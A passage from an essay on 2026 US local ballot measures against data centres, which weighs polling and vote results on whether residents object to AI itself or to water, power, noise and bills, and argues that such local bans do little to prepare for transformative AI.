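The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that, across the country, 77% of those who voted on the measures opposed data centre development.

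*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures in a September count had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Collecting signatures takes far more effort than telling a pollster that the government has done too little. But no state voted on a statewide measure. In Ohio, campaigners failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts.

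#### Opposition to AI or to the building

Most of the evidence suggests that people object to the data centre buildings. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters complained about water, electricity, land and the noise of cooling systems. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments opposed new data centres, mainly over water and power. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

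Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* attributes opposition to data centres to bills and noise rather than hostility to AI, and reports that people's politics made little difference. In Annenberg's survey, however, 57% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 38% of Republicans. Democrats were also gloomier about AI and more worried about their jobs. This doesn't prove that worry about AI causes the opposition, because Democrats may also care more about water and pollution. But some people may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of AI they can vote on.

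Opposition to local data centers was already widespread before the election. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one near them, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Annenberg had found only 49% opposed a couple of months earlier, partly because 30% of its respondents chose "neither". *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported in September that opinion had worsened since January, though many people were still unsure. In the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities again opposed building data centers locally.

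The measures do very little to prepare for transformative AI. A ban in Piqua, Ohio, doesn't stop a company from building in the next county or another country. There are only seventeen bans in a nation with more than 35,000 cities, towns and townships. Many of the measures set their limits in megawatts, so they don't distinguish a building that trains a dangerous model from one that streams films. If hundreds more places followed, the shortage of sites could slow AI development, which people who want a pause might welcome. But the pause would be unplanned, with no inspectors and no decision about when to end it.

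The votes are better evidence about what moves people to act. A data centre is in a known place, residents see its cost on their monthly bills, and they can stop it by collecting enough signatures. Job losses from AI are scattered among employers who may not admit the cause, and Americans cannot demand better unemployment insurance through a national referendum. This fits the disaster research fairly well, since in both cases people respond to costs and benefits they can see.

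Politicians have begun to campaign on opposition to data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them a central theme of his Senate campaign in Ohio, called his Republican opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. Democrats did well everywhere that year, so the issue may not have decided the race. But other candidates will probably copy him, and a promise to block a data centre is easier to keep than a promise to prepare a country for AI.

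A few of the measures do plan for problems that might arise later. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a rule that developers of the largest data centres must give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. The guarantees could protect the town if a project failed halfway, but they would not help a resident who lost an office job to the software running in the data centre.
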